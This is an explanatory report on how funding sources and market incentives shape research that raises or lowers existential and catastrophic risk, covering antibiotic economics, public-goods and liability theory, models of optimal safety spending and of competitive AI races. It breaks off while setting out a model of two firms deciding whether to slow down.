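# How Money Shapes Research That Raises or Lowers Existential Risk

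## What the question is, and who pays for research

Companies, governments and philanthropists pay for most scientific research, each for their own reasons. That includes research that could prevent a global catastrophe and research that could cause one. Economists, historians and medical researchers have studied how much funders' motives determine which research gets done.

Bacteria evolve resistance to widely used antibiotics, so doctors usually hold new ones back, and the World Health Organization classes most of them as "Reserve", for last-line treatment only. IFPMA (2025), the drug makers' international federation, says such a drug costs far more to develop than its sales can return. In 2024, the two best-selling recent antibiotics brought in $336 million and $219 million across the G7 countries and the European Union, according to *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation*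 (Goh, McEnany and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, the American company Gilead sold $14.3 billion of Biktarvy, a daily HIV pill that patients take for life, in 2025.

The figures are for different years, and the antibiotic totals leave out most of the world and don't account for rebates, but correcting for these problems could not close a gap of around forty to one. The gap also doesn't measure the drugs' value to the public. Biktarvy keeps people alive, and Goh and colleagues cite a projection that better antibiotics against one large group of bacteria could save more than 11 million lives by 2050. But sellers earn money by the dose, and much of a reserve antibiotic's value comes from having it available, even when it isn't used.

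The question is whether the source of funding causes research that would lower the risk of catastrophe to go undone, or research that raises it to go ahead. A match between a funder's interests and a researcher's topic is not enough to show this, because funders choose researchers as well as influencing them. A grant changes little if the researcher would have done the same work anyway, and a refusal changes little if another funder pays for the work.

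### The terms

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as a threat to end intelligent life from Earth before its time, or to destroy its future potential drastically and permanently. The definition includes "before its time" because humanity will die out eventually. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction at the heat death of the universe would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision. The loss of potential covers cases with survivors, such as a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers. Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the matter typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but granted that such numbers rest heavily on subjective judgement.

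Catastrophic risk, a wider term that includes existential risk, means a risk of death or damage on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Humanity recovered from catastrophes such as the Spanish flu and the two world wars, and Bostrom notes that they scarcely show on a graph of world population. This report needs the wider term because nobody has records of an existential catastrophe, so almost everything researchers know about money and disaster comes from smaller harms.

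Risk-reducing research is expected mainly to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Risk-increasing research has results that make a catastrophe more likely, whatever its purpose. Dual-use research has results that can both protect and harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) mentions machine-learning methods for finding new medicines, which have also advanced the design of chemical weapons.

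In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a hospital buys a reserve antibiotic, patients elsewhere also benefit, because resistant infections spread, but they pay nothing towards it. A public good is something that benefits everyone once it exists and that nobody can be excluded from, so each person gains by letting others pay. A survey of dangerous asteroids is a public good because it protects even countries that didn't contribute.

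Bostrom also named the policy idea behind much of this discussion, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* described it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all technologies that lessen the hazards of other technologies. He argued that a ban will probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many states act independently, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not where a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's list of technologies to accelerate includes vaccines, antibacterial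 drugs, protective gear and diagnostics. *Differential technology development* (Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) takes low-emission technology as its model, because developing such technology early helps to curb climate change.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He suggests that public opposition made certain nuclear technologies so costly to develop that nobody developed them, despite their commercial promise. He offers this as a plausible example, without documenting it. If he is right, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on law and public opinion, which therefore help determine what research gets funded.

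### Research that belongs to both classes

All of this assumes that someone can tell protective research from dangerous research, but one project is often both. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from AI, where safety research is work to make systems less likely to cause serious harm and capability research is work to make them able to do more.

Suppose a team wants a language model to respect what people want, so it trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. This looks like safety research, but training on people's preferences over summaries, answers to questions and computer code also tends to make the model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Companies use the same sort of feedback to improve search engines, advertising and machine translation. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this gain in capability a "capabilities externality". They consider its effect on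 risk mixed: a more capable model can avoid mistakes that a weaker one makes, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it to. Work on capabilities can also improve safety. General pretraining, which companies pay for because it makes models more accurate, also makes them more robust.

It is hard to tell how money affects safety research when the same work also improves a product. A company might pay for preference training entirely because it makes the product better, and the payment would then be no evidence that the company is willing to spend on safety for its own sake. An analyst adding up safety budgets could reasonably include the project or leave it out.

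Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how much a method improves a safety score and how much it raises general ability, and aim to improve the balance. They show that this is feasible for anomaly detection, the task of noticing when a system encounters something unfamiliar. Scores on that task tend to rise with general accuracy, but some methods raise them with little gain in accuracy. The proposal works for effects that a benchmark can measure in a single model. It would miss effects on people's behaviour, such as a company releasing a product sooner because the safety work had reassured its managers, a worry that Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention.

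AI is not special here. Nielsen goes through several technologies that informed people confidently put on opposite sides:

- A missile shield protects the country that builds it. It may also make that country readier to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation.
- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could limit global warming. It could also disrupt the Indian monsoon, and Bostrom has listed forms of it that a lone individual could use among the technologies not to develop.
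- Vaccines look plainly protective, and Nielsen thinks that on balance they are, but a state with a biological weapon could vaccinate its own side first.

Opinion also changes over time. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it would help to control the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now say so, though he finds it plausible that advanced AI will prove essential to protection. Some technologies are still easy to sort, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, and Nielsen says that the effect of current technologies on risk is often reasonably clear. The hardest to judge are new technologies and long-run effects, which funders of work on existential risk have to assess. Nielsen advises these funders to have independent people regularly reassess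 each line of work.

### The payers and their rewards

The United States spent $937 billion on research and development in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. NCSES records who pays separately from who does the work, so a federal grant to a university counts as federal money. It groups payers into the federal government, business, and a remainder that is mainly universities, other levels of government and nonprofit organisations, and that includes philanthropy. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, finds that the private sector has led much of the recent growth after inflation. The association, which has an interest in federal grants, calls this trend an imbalance. Lalitha Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, names business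 and the military as the dominant funders of research.

Companies need sales. Gilead spent $5.8 billion on research and development in 2025, about a fifth of its revenue, which came overwhelmingly from products already on the market. Managers also have to satisfy shareholders. Gilead's annual results open with product sales and go on to earnings per share, dividends and share buybacks. On the day they came out, Bloomberg's *Gilead’s 2026 Forecast Falls Short of Investor Expectations* (2026) reported that the company expected up to $30 billion in product sales for the coming year, just under the analysts' average estimate. Small companies need money to survive. Goh and colleagues attribute most antibacterial innovation to small biotechnology firms, which need income in the first years after a launch, when sales are lowest. Companies can still do risk-reducing research under these pressures,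 and do it most readily when it also sells something, protects their reputation or keeps them in business.

Governments can pay for things that nobody buys, but they face pressures of their own. Elected politicians respond to their constituents, as Sundaram notes, so a danger that voters have heard of is more likely to get funding than an obscure one. Governments also fund research for security, which can include both protection and weapons. Sundaram reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, channels over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities. That is roughly £170,000 each, and the sum alone does not show that any university changed its research. The National Institutes of Health studies disease and NASA has run a programme to track asteroids because Congress created them for that work or later assigned it to them. A danger that no agency is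 responsible for can easily go unfunded.

Philanthropists have no customers or voters to please. They follow their own values, and many care about their reputation. Bostrom thought donors get less of a "feel-good dividend" from reducing existential risk than from other causes, because it causes no suffering in anyone alive now. He wanted the public to give more credit to people who spend their money on global safety.

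In practice, governments and private funders support some of the same research. Six G7 governments and three charitable foundations finance CARB-X, a large funder of early antibacterial research. Hendrycks had fellowships from both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, when he wrote about AI risk.

Researchers also want publications, jobs and the respect of colleagues. Sundaram describes how laboratory heads choose topics with career progress, available funding and research fashion in mind, and how doctoral students then mostly work on what the head has chosen. Prestige can therefore strengthen financial incentives or counteract them. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reasons why researchers neglect a problem. Some are economic, such as benefits too widely spread for anyone to pay for, and another is that colleagues do not think some subjects respectable.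 Personal stakes also affect how researchers judge danger. Bostrom complained that the review of potentially hazardous physics experiments often depended on the integrity of people who wanted the experiments to go ahead.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Because so many motives influence research, it is hard to prove that money was the decisive one. Large companies had 92 antibiotic candidates in their pipelines in 2021 and 60 at the next count, according to *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP attributes the retreat of big drug makers to low revenue, but the science might also have become harder. IFPMA rejects that explanation and points to a healthier stock of projects at the laboratory stage, though it speaks for companies that would gain from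 higher payments. Goh and colleagues did not design their revenue study to identify causes. Settling the question would require knowing what the same companies would have done if antibiotics had paid better.

Economic models supply that missing comparison by assumption. They can prove that a conclusion follows if people want certain things, but they cannot establish that people want those things or how large the effect is. In experiments, researchers can vary the payoffs at random, which gives firm evidence of cause inside the laboratory, but the players risk only small sums of money, not extinction. In surveys, researchers can ask about real catastrophes, but respondents who say they would pay to prevent one don't have to hand over the money.

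Statistical studies of real research address the question most directly when something outside the researchers' control changes the money at stake, such as a law that suddenly enlarges the market for one kind of drug. But these studies mostly cover ordinary products, so their findings are less directly about existential risk. Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies can reveal a funding effect, a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concludes. The link alone does not show whether the sponsor biased the results or chose promising projects.

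Letters and memos in company archives can record what managers knew and why they paid for research. These archives come largely from firms that ended up in court, so they are a poor guide to how often companies behave as those firms did. Budgets and grant records show how much each payer spent, but not what would have happened without the money. Their totals also depend on how the compiler sorted the projects.

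Case histories show the order of events and sometimes the motive, but even a famous case can leave the motive unclear. In the 1970s, molecular biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before any harm had occurred, and then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. They acknowledged that they would lose worthwhile science by waiting. Sundaram still asks whether they were trying to prevent stricter rules from outside.

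Trials of funding reforms deliberately change how research is paid for and are the most direct test of whether money affects it, if there is something to compare the result with and the trial runs long enough. A government that guarantees a drug maker's income can see within a year that the income has risen, but it may wait a decade or more to learn whether the guarantee has led anyone to invent a new drug.

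## Economic theory: why private buyers pay too little for lower catastrophic risk

Bostrom treats the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such goods, and Bostrom adds that even a large nation would capture only a small part of the value. The problem is worse for existential risk than for most global public goods because the benefit extends to nearly all future generations. Even a world government would capture only the share that goes to people now alive. Bostrom thinks future people would pay astronomical sums for a slightly greater effort on their behalf, but they have no way to trade with people alive today.

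The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made a related argument in *Catastrophe* (2004). According to the Stanford economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Posner reasoned from the value of life that people would pay a great deal to avoid existential risks.

Andrew Leigh, an economist in the Australian government, discusses both arguments in a Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He says that society gains more from an effort to lower the risk than the person making the effort does. He also says that research is biased towards dangerous capabilities, because they bring their developers profit or strategic advantage. Developers have less reason to work on defences, which also benefit rivals and future generations.

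Bargaining or government action can fix many externalities. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, begins with a noisy bakery whose few neighbours can bargain with the baker or accept free bread as compensation. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, too many people suffer for bargaining to work, but a government can step in. Global pollution needs an agreement between governments, and if the damage comes decades later, politicians have little to gain from acting now. The essay argues that AI has all of these problems, and that people also disagree about whether the danger is real.

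### A billion-dollar project

Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 1 in 100,000. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so the project is worth about $100 to each American.

| Who decides | What they count | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| A firm worth $1 trillion | Its own survival | $10 million |
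| The United States | 340 million lives | $34 billion |
| The whole world, at American values | 8 billion lives | $800 billion |

The firm declines. If it also counted the lives of 100,000 employees, the value would only double to $20 million. The firm would have to be worth $100 trillion to break even on its own survival alone.

The United States should pay even if no other country does. Other countries would benefit for free, but the United States would still have a net benefit of $33 billion. A country of 10 million people with the same valuation would break even. Free riding between countries therefore cannot fully explain why governments neglect projects like this one. A government might wait in the hope that another will pay, but if none does, a large country loses more by waiting than it would have spent.

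Free riding explains more when a project costs more than any one country would gain from it, which in this example means a cost between $34 billion and $800 billion. It also matters when one country cannot do the job alone. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, but giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part.

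Other explanations for government neglect are domestic. The treasury never receives the $34 billion as revenue, and ministers cannot point to a catastrophe they averted. Leigh notes that the costs of prevention fall immediately on a few people, while the benefits come later and are spread across many, and that future people cannot vote. Officials may also doubt the figure of 1 in 100,000, which nobody can check for most real projects.

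Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, economists multiply by 1,000 and get $10 million. The method becomes unreliable as the risk grows, because someone who would pay that $10,000 may not be able to pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The estimate also depends on what people can afford, so the last row of the table would be lower if it used valuations from poorer countries.

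The figure leaves out future people. It also leaves out what is lost when everyone dies together, such as the families and institutions that people who accept dangerous jobs expect to outlive them. Including future people raises the total by an amount that depends on ethics and the discount rate. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

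In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley advise against basing the case for government action on future people. Many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and the argument also leads to conclusions that are too extreme. The American calculation doesn't need that premise because it counts only people who are alive and can vote.

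### Harms larger than the firm

A court could in principle make a firm take other people's losses into account, by making it pay for them afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 why this fails for very large harms, and called it the judgment-proof problem. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes will choose its spending on care, *c*, to keep this total as low as possible:

*c* + *p*(*c*) × min(*L*, *W*)

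Here *p*(*c*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on care, *L* is the harm, and *W* is everything the firm owns. Once the harm exceeds the firm's wealth, further harm doesn't change how much the firm spends on care. The firm also has too little reason to buy insurance, because it would mostly cover losses the firm could never have paid.

If damages are $10 million per death, a firm worth $1 trillion can pay for at most 100,000 deaths, so liability gives it the right incentive only up to that number. If an accident at one of its laboratories started a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the damages would be $100 trillion and the firm could pay 1 per cent of them. A biotechnology company worth $100 million could pay for only ten deaths. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. No court would exist after an extinction, so the threat of a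 lawsuit adds nothing to the firm's interest in its own survival.

### The reply that developers would die too

People who develop a dangerous technology would die along with everyone else, but that gives them too little reason for caution to replace the threat of lawsuits. At the same valuation of $10 million per life, someone who adds a 0.1 percent risk of death for everyone bears $10,000 of the cost, while 340 million other Americans bear $3.4 trillion. A person who counts only their own life would find the risk worth taking for any personal gain above $10,000. A rich executive may value their life at far more, but even at $1 billion, the executive's own share of the cost is $1 million, a tiny fraction of the total.

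Someone who cares about humanity may still choose to deploy a dangerous AI system. Katja Grace gives an example in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A person must choose between deploying the largest AI model so far and trying to call the project off. They believe some model will eventually be large enough to threaten humanity, and put the chance that it is this one at 1 per cent. They value humanity's future more than their career, but less than ten times as much, so avoiding the 1 per cent risk is worth less than a tenth of their career to them. Calling off the project would damage their career more than that, so they deploy the model. If calling it off would end their career, they would do so only if they valued humanity's future more than 100 times as much as that career.

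Grace's other reason is coordination. If someone else would deploy the model anyway, stopping saves almost nobody. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies this to an AI researcher who is thinking of resigning. The company would hire a replacement, so the risk would change only by the difference in skill between the two. One reader of the essay replied that a chief executive can lower the risk, because he or she controls where the company's money goes.

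That reply has some force. Self-preservation should restrain a person who believes the danger is large and near, and whose own choice makes a real difference to it. At a 10 per cent risk, the personal cost is already $1 million on the standard valuation, and probably more, since people don't treat large risks as a simple multiple of small ones. But much depends on what the person expects to gain. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) considers an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but might, once, kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends on γ, a number for how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

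- With γ = 1, where each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, people would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction.
- With γ = 2 or 3, they accept 2 per cent or less.
- If the AI would also halve death rates, they accept about 25 per cent even with γ = 3, because an individual who wants to live cares little whether cancer or AI is the cause of death.

Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk-averse. A developer who hopes that AI will cure their own diseases could accept a very high risk for selfish reasons.

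### How much a society should spend

Jones had worked on a more general version of the problem in *Life and Growth* (2016), where new technologies bring both growth and deaths. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and it may be best to slow or even stop risky technology. The formula he uses for utility shows why. When γ is above 1, a year of life is worth this many years of consumption:

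*ū* × *c*^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

Here *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant for the value of being alive. Suppose that γ is 2 and a year of life is now worth four years of consumption. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth nine years of the new, higher consumption. The value rises because richer people gain less from additional consumption, so they value extra years of life more by comparison.

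*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a "pivot to safety" and cites the rising share of health care in total spending as evidence. This is weak evidence about shared risks because a patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit personally, so health spending shows what people pay when there is no externality. The paper also cites the growth in research on alternative energy, which is more relevant, although energy companies can sell what they develop.

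Jones's 2025 paper asks how much to spend against existential risk from AI. One representative person has an income, spends a share *s* of it on lowering the risk, and consumes the rest. After a period of ten years, either the catastrophe kills everyone or the danger is over. The person gives no weight to future generations. The best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which give 1.8 per cent of GDP.

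Jones's more detailed baseline assumes that the risk starts at 1 per cent, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. The share drops to 8.3 per cent if the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the average optimal share was 8.1 per cent. Spending at least 1 per cent was optimal in 65 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing was optimal in 33 per cent.

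These shares look too high on the paper's own assumptions, at least in the version of March 2025. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the cost is four times the benefit. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula compares the value of life, in years of consumption, with a share of income that people pay for ten years, without dividing by ten. With that corrected, the baseline case supports no spending, because the first $85,000 per person, equal to one year's GDP, removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. The share of simulations in which the best amount is zero would also be well above a third.

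The broader argument still holds in a weaker form. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk, or a sixtieth of a 5 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

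The answer depends mostly on how much risk a dollar removes. For AI, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models a company that must keep the risk it creates each month under a cap and fall no more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. In the main scenario, putting all the company's computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as that, the company could not meet both limits whatever it did. The scenario rests on the judgements of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

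Jones calculates what people would choose if they decided together, which is very different from what a company would choose. He writes that AI companies' actions have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Growth and risk

If richer societies want more safety, economic growth might eventually solve the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model of this, in which a single planner decides for all of civilisation. Technology, *A*, grows steadily and sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The chance of catastrophe at any time is

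δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k*, α and β are positive constants. Risk rises with technology and falls as the planner gives up more consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could always become safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all its gains into safety. Otherwise a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

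At first people are poor and value consumption more than safety, so the planner gives up no consumption to reduce risk, and risk rises. Later the planner starts to pay for safety. If γ is above 1, risk then falls towards zero fast enough that civilisation may survive indefinitely. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually.

In their illustration, γ is 1.5, growth is 2 per cent a year and the current risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Risk peaks around the middle of this century and then falls slowly, by about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, which would halve it in around 170 years. Civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. They chose some settings to make the graph clear, so this isn't a forecast.

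Faster growth makes survival more likely in this model, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. Jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. The result applies to growth in all technologies together, and they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than speeding up all technologies. The result is also less clear if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with them, because faster growth may then just bring the same dangers forward.

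According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised an early version of the model for tying risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they have addressed this criticism in the current model, where technology raises risk directly.

The assumption of a planner is harder to defend. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that risk may never decline if people fail to coordinate. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early version in 2019, one critic objected that fear of a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a country becomes. Even without rivals, growth does not remove the externality. If everyone valued their life at $20 million instead of $10 million, a developer who added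 a 0.1 percent risk would bear $20,000 of the cost and 340 million others would bear $6.8 trillion, so the developer's share of the cost would not change.

### When customers pay for safety

Markets do reward some kinds of safety. Customers avoid products that fail, so companies pay for safety research to keep their customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. This gives developers a commercial reason to prevent both. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, so companies evidently see some advantage in them, although they may also hope to please regulators or their own staff.

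Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent harm when it falls on the customer, happens soon, and is easy to trace to the seller. If a coding assistant deletes a client's files, the client can switch to another supplier the same week. A laboratory will pay more for a cabinet that keeps germs away from its own technicians. A company also has an incentive to prevent disasters that harm outsiders if it would survive and lose sales afterwards, but that incentive cannot exceed what the company is worth.

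Buyers have much less incentive to pay for safety when everyone shares the risk. A customer might gladly pay $100 to cut the risk to all humanity by 1 in 100,000, but buying the safer of two products changes that risk by only one customer's share. In another of AI Impacts' examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that relying on such AI systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and this bothers them. But their own purchase has little effect on that outcome, so they hire the AI lawyer and save $9,900.

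Research that customers pay for can reduce catastrophic risk by accident, when the same fault causes small failures and large ones. Otherwise, safety and service compete for the same money and equipment. One of Gan's policies cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but reduces the value customers get from five years of service by 13 per cent. Customers as a group might think this worthwhile, but a single customer who moved to a slower, safer company would lose some service and leave the risk almost unchanged.

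## Models of competition: how a race moves money from safety to speed

A company that moves more slowly to be safer also falls behind its rivals. Economists model this as a race for a prize, in which spending on safety leaves less money for speed. The models below are about AI, but most of their reasoning applies to any technology where there is an advantage to being first.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both pay for proper safety work, each wins half the time. A developer that cuts safety to go faster beats a careful rival 70 per cent of the time, but adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If both cut, they are level again and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. On average, a developer can expect:

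| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 27 |
| Developer cuts safety | 63 | 40 |

Cutting pays whatever the rival does, so both cut and get 40 each, when they could have had 50.

Now suppose a disaster also costs each developer an amount *L*, such as the value of its other business. Cutting safety gains the developer 13 but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing *L*, so it leaves the developer worse off on average once *L* exceeds 130, whether or not the rival is careful.

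Owners who share the danger will therefore be careful if they have enough to lose, which in this example means more than the whole prize. Smaller risks restrain them less. If each cut added 1 percentage point of risk instead of 10, *L* would have to exceed 1,930, more than 19 times the prize.

Even a very large *L* may not keep developers careful if one careless developer is enough to endanger both. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent as soon as either developer cuts safety, and a second cut adds nothing. A developer who expects the other to cut then faces the same chance of losing *L* either way, so it cuts too, however large *L* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race to deploy AI, in which players go early as if the risk did not exist. But if *L* is above 30, the two-developer example also has a better outcome,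 in which each developer is careful because it expects the other to be.

### Skill, enmity and what rivals know

The rivals in the two-developer example are equally skilled. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let skill vary. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

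A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit, and expects the loser to earn nothing, has an enmity of 1 even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the team gets *s* instead of *s* × (1 − *e*). But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance at

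*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take less care when there are more of them, when enmity is higher, and when μ is small, which means that cutting corners counts for more than skill.

If each team knows its own skill, weak teams cut safety the most. Cutting safety makes a team worse off only in races it would have won anyway, and a weak team would win few races.

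If everyone's skill is public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's safety, *s*, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, so a leader with a close rival has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

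With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Teams that know they are weak have little to lose by skimping on safety, and leaders that know a rival is close have reason to do the same. Once teams know their own skill, however, learning their rivals' skill can lower the risk. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own skill and 67 per cent if all skills are public. Adding teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then unlikely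 to be weak.

Later work is more favorable to openness. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) report a finding by two of them and Andrew Park that publishing capabilities lowers risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### Cheaper computing power and more competitors

Jensen and colleagues study how the price of computing power (compute) affects the choice between safety and speed. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. They use θ for how much harder.

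When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. This lowers the risk only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling compute for both purposes would then reduce the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29 per cent if θ is 2, but raise them by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. A tax on compute would therefore lower the risk in the first case and raise it in the second.

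A government or a donor could instead give one developer cheap compute. If the subsidy is so large that nobody else can compete, the recipient can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, because the recipient spends part of it on performance. The result for large subsidies assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount. Companies usually earn more from better products, so even an unchallenged leader would have reason to keep spending on performance.

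When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one often lowers the risk more, because a reckless developer cuts safety to keep up with a subsidised rival and a careful one mostly doesn't. But if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to support its rival, provided only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

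*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the money goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can happen in the two-developer example if a developer that cuts safety alone wins 90 per cent of the time instead of 70, and *L* is 250. If both cut safety, each can expect to lose 10. But a developer that stayed careful while its rival cut safety could expect to lose 16, and one that dropped out could expect to lose 25, because the disaster would reach it anyway.

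UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, says this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds every firm would ease the pressure on each to keep pace. The school also reports that extra resources can make development safer when few firms compete, which is an argument for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

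### When companies hold back without a government

Limiting competition also protects the remaining companies' profits, which critics of government intervention in AI have raised as an objection. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to full, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms' technology is at or below the threshold. If either firm's technology goes above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's technology improves.

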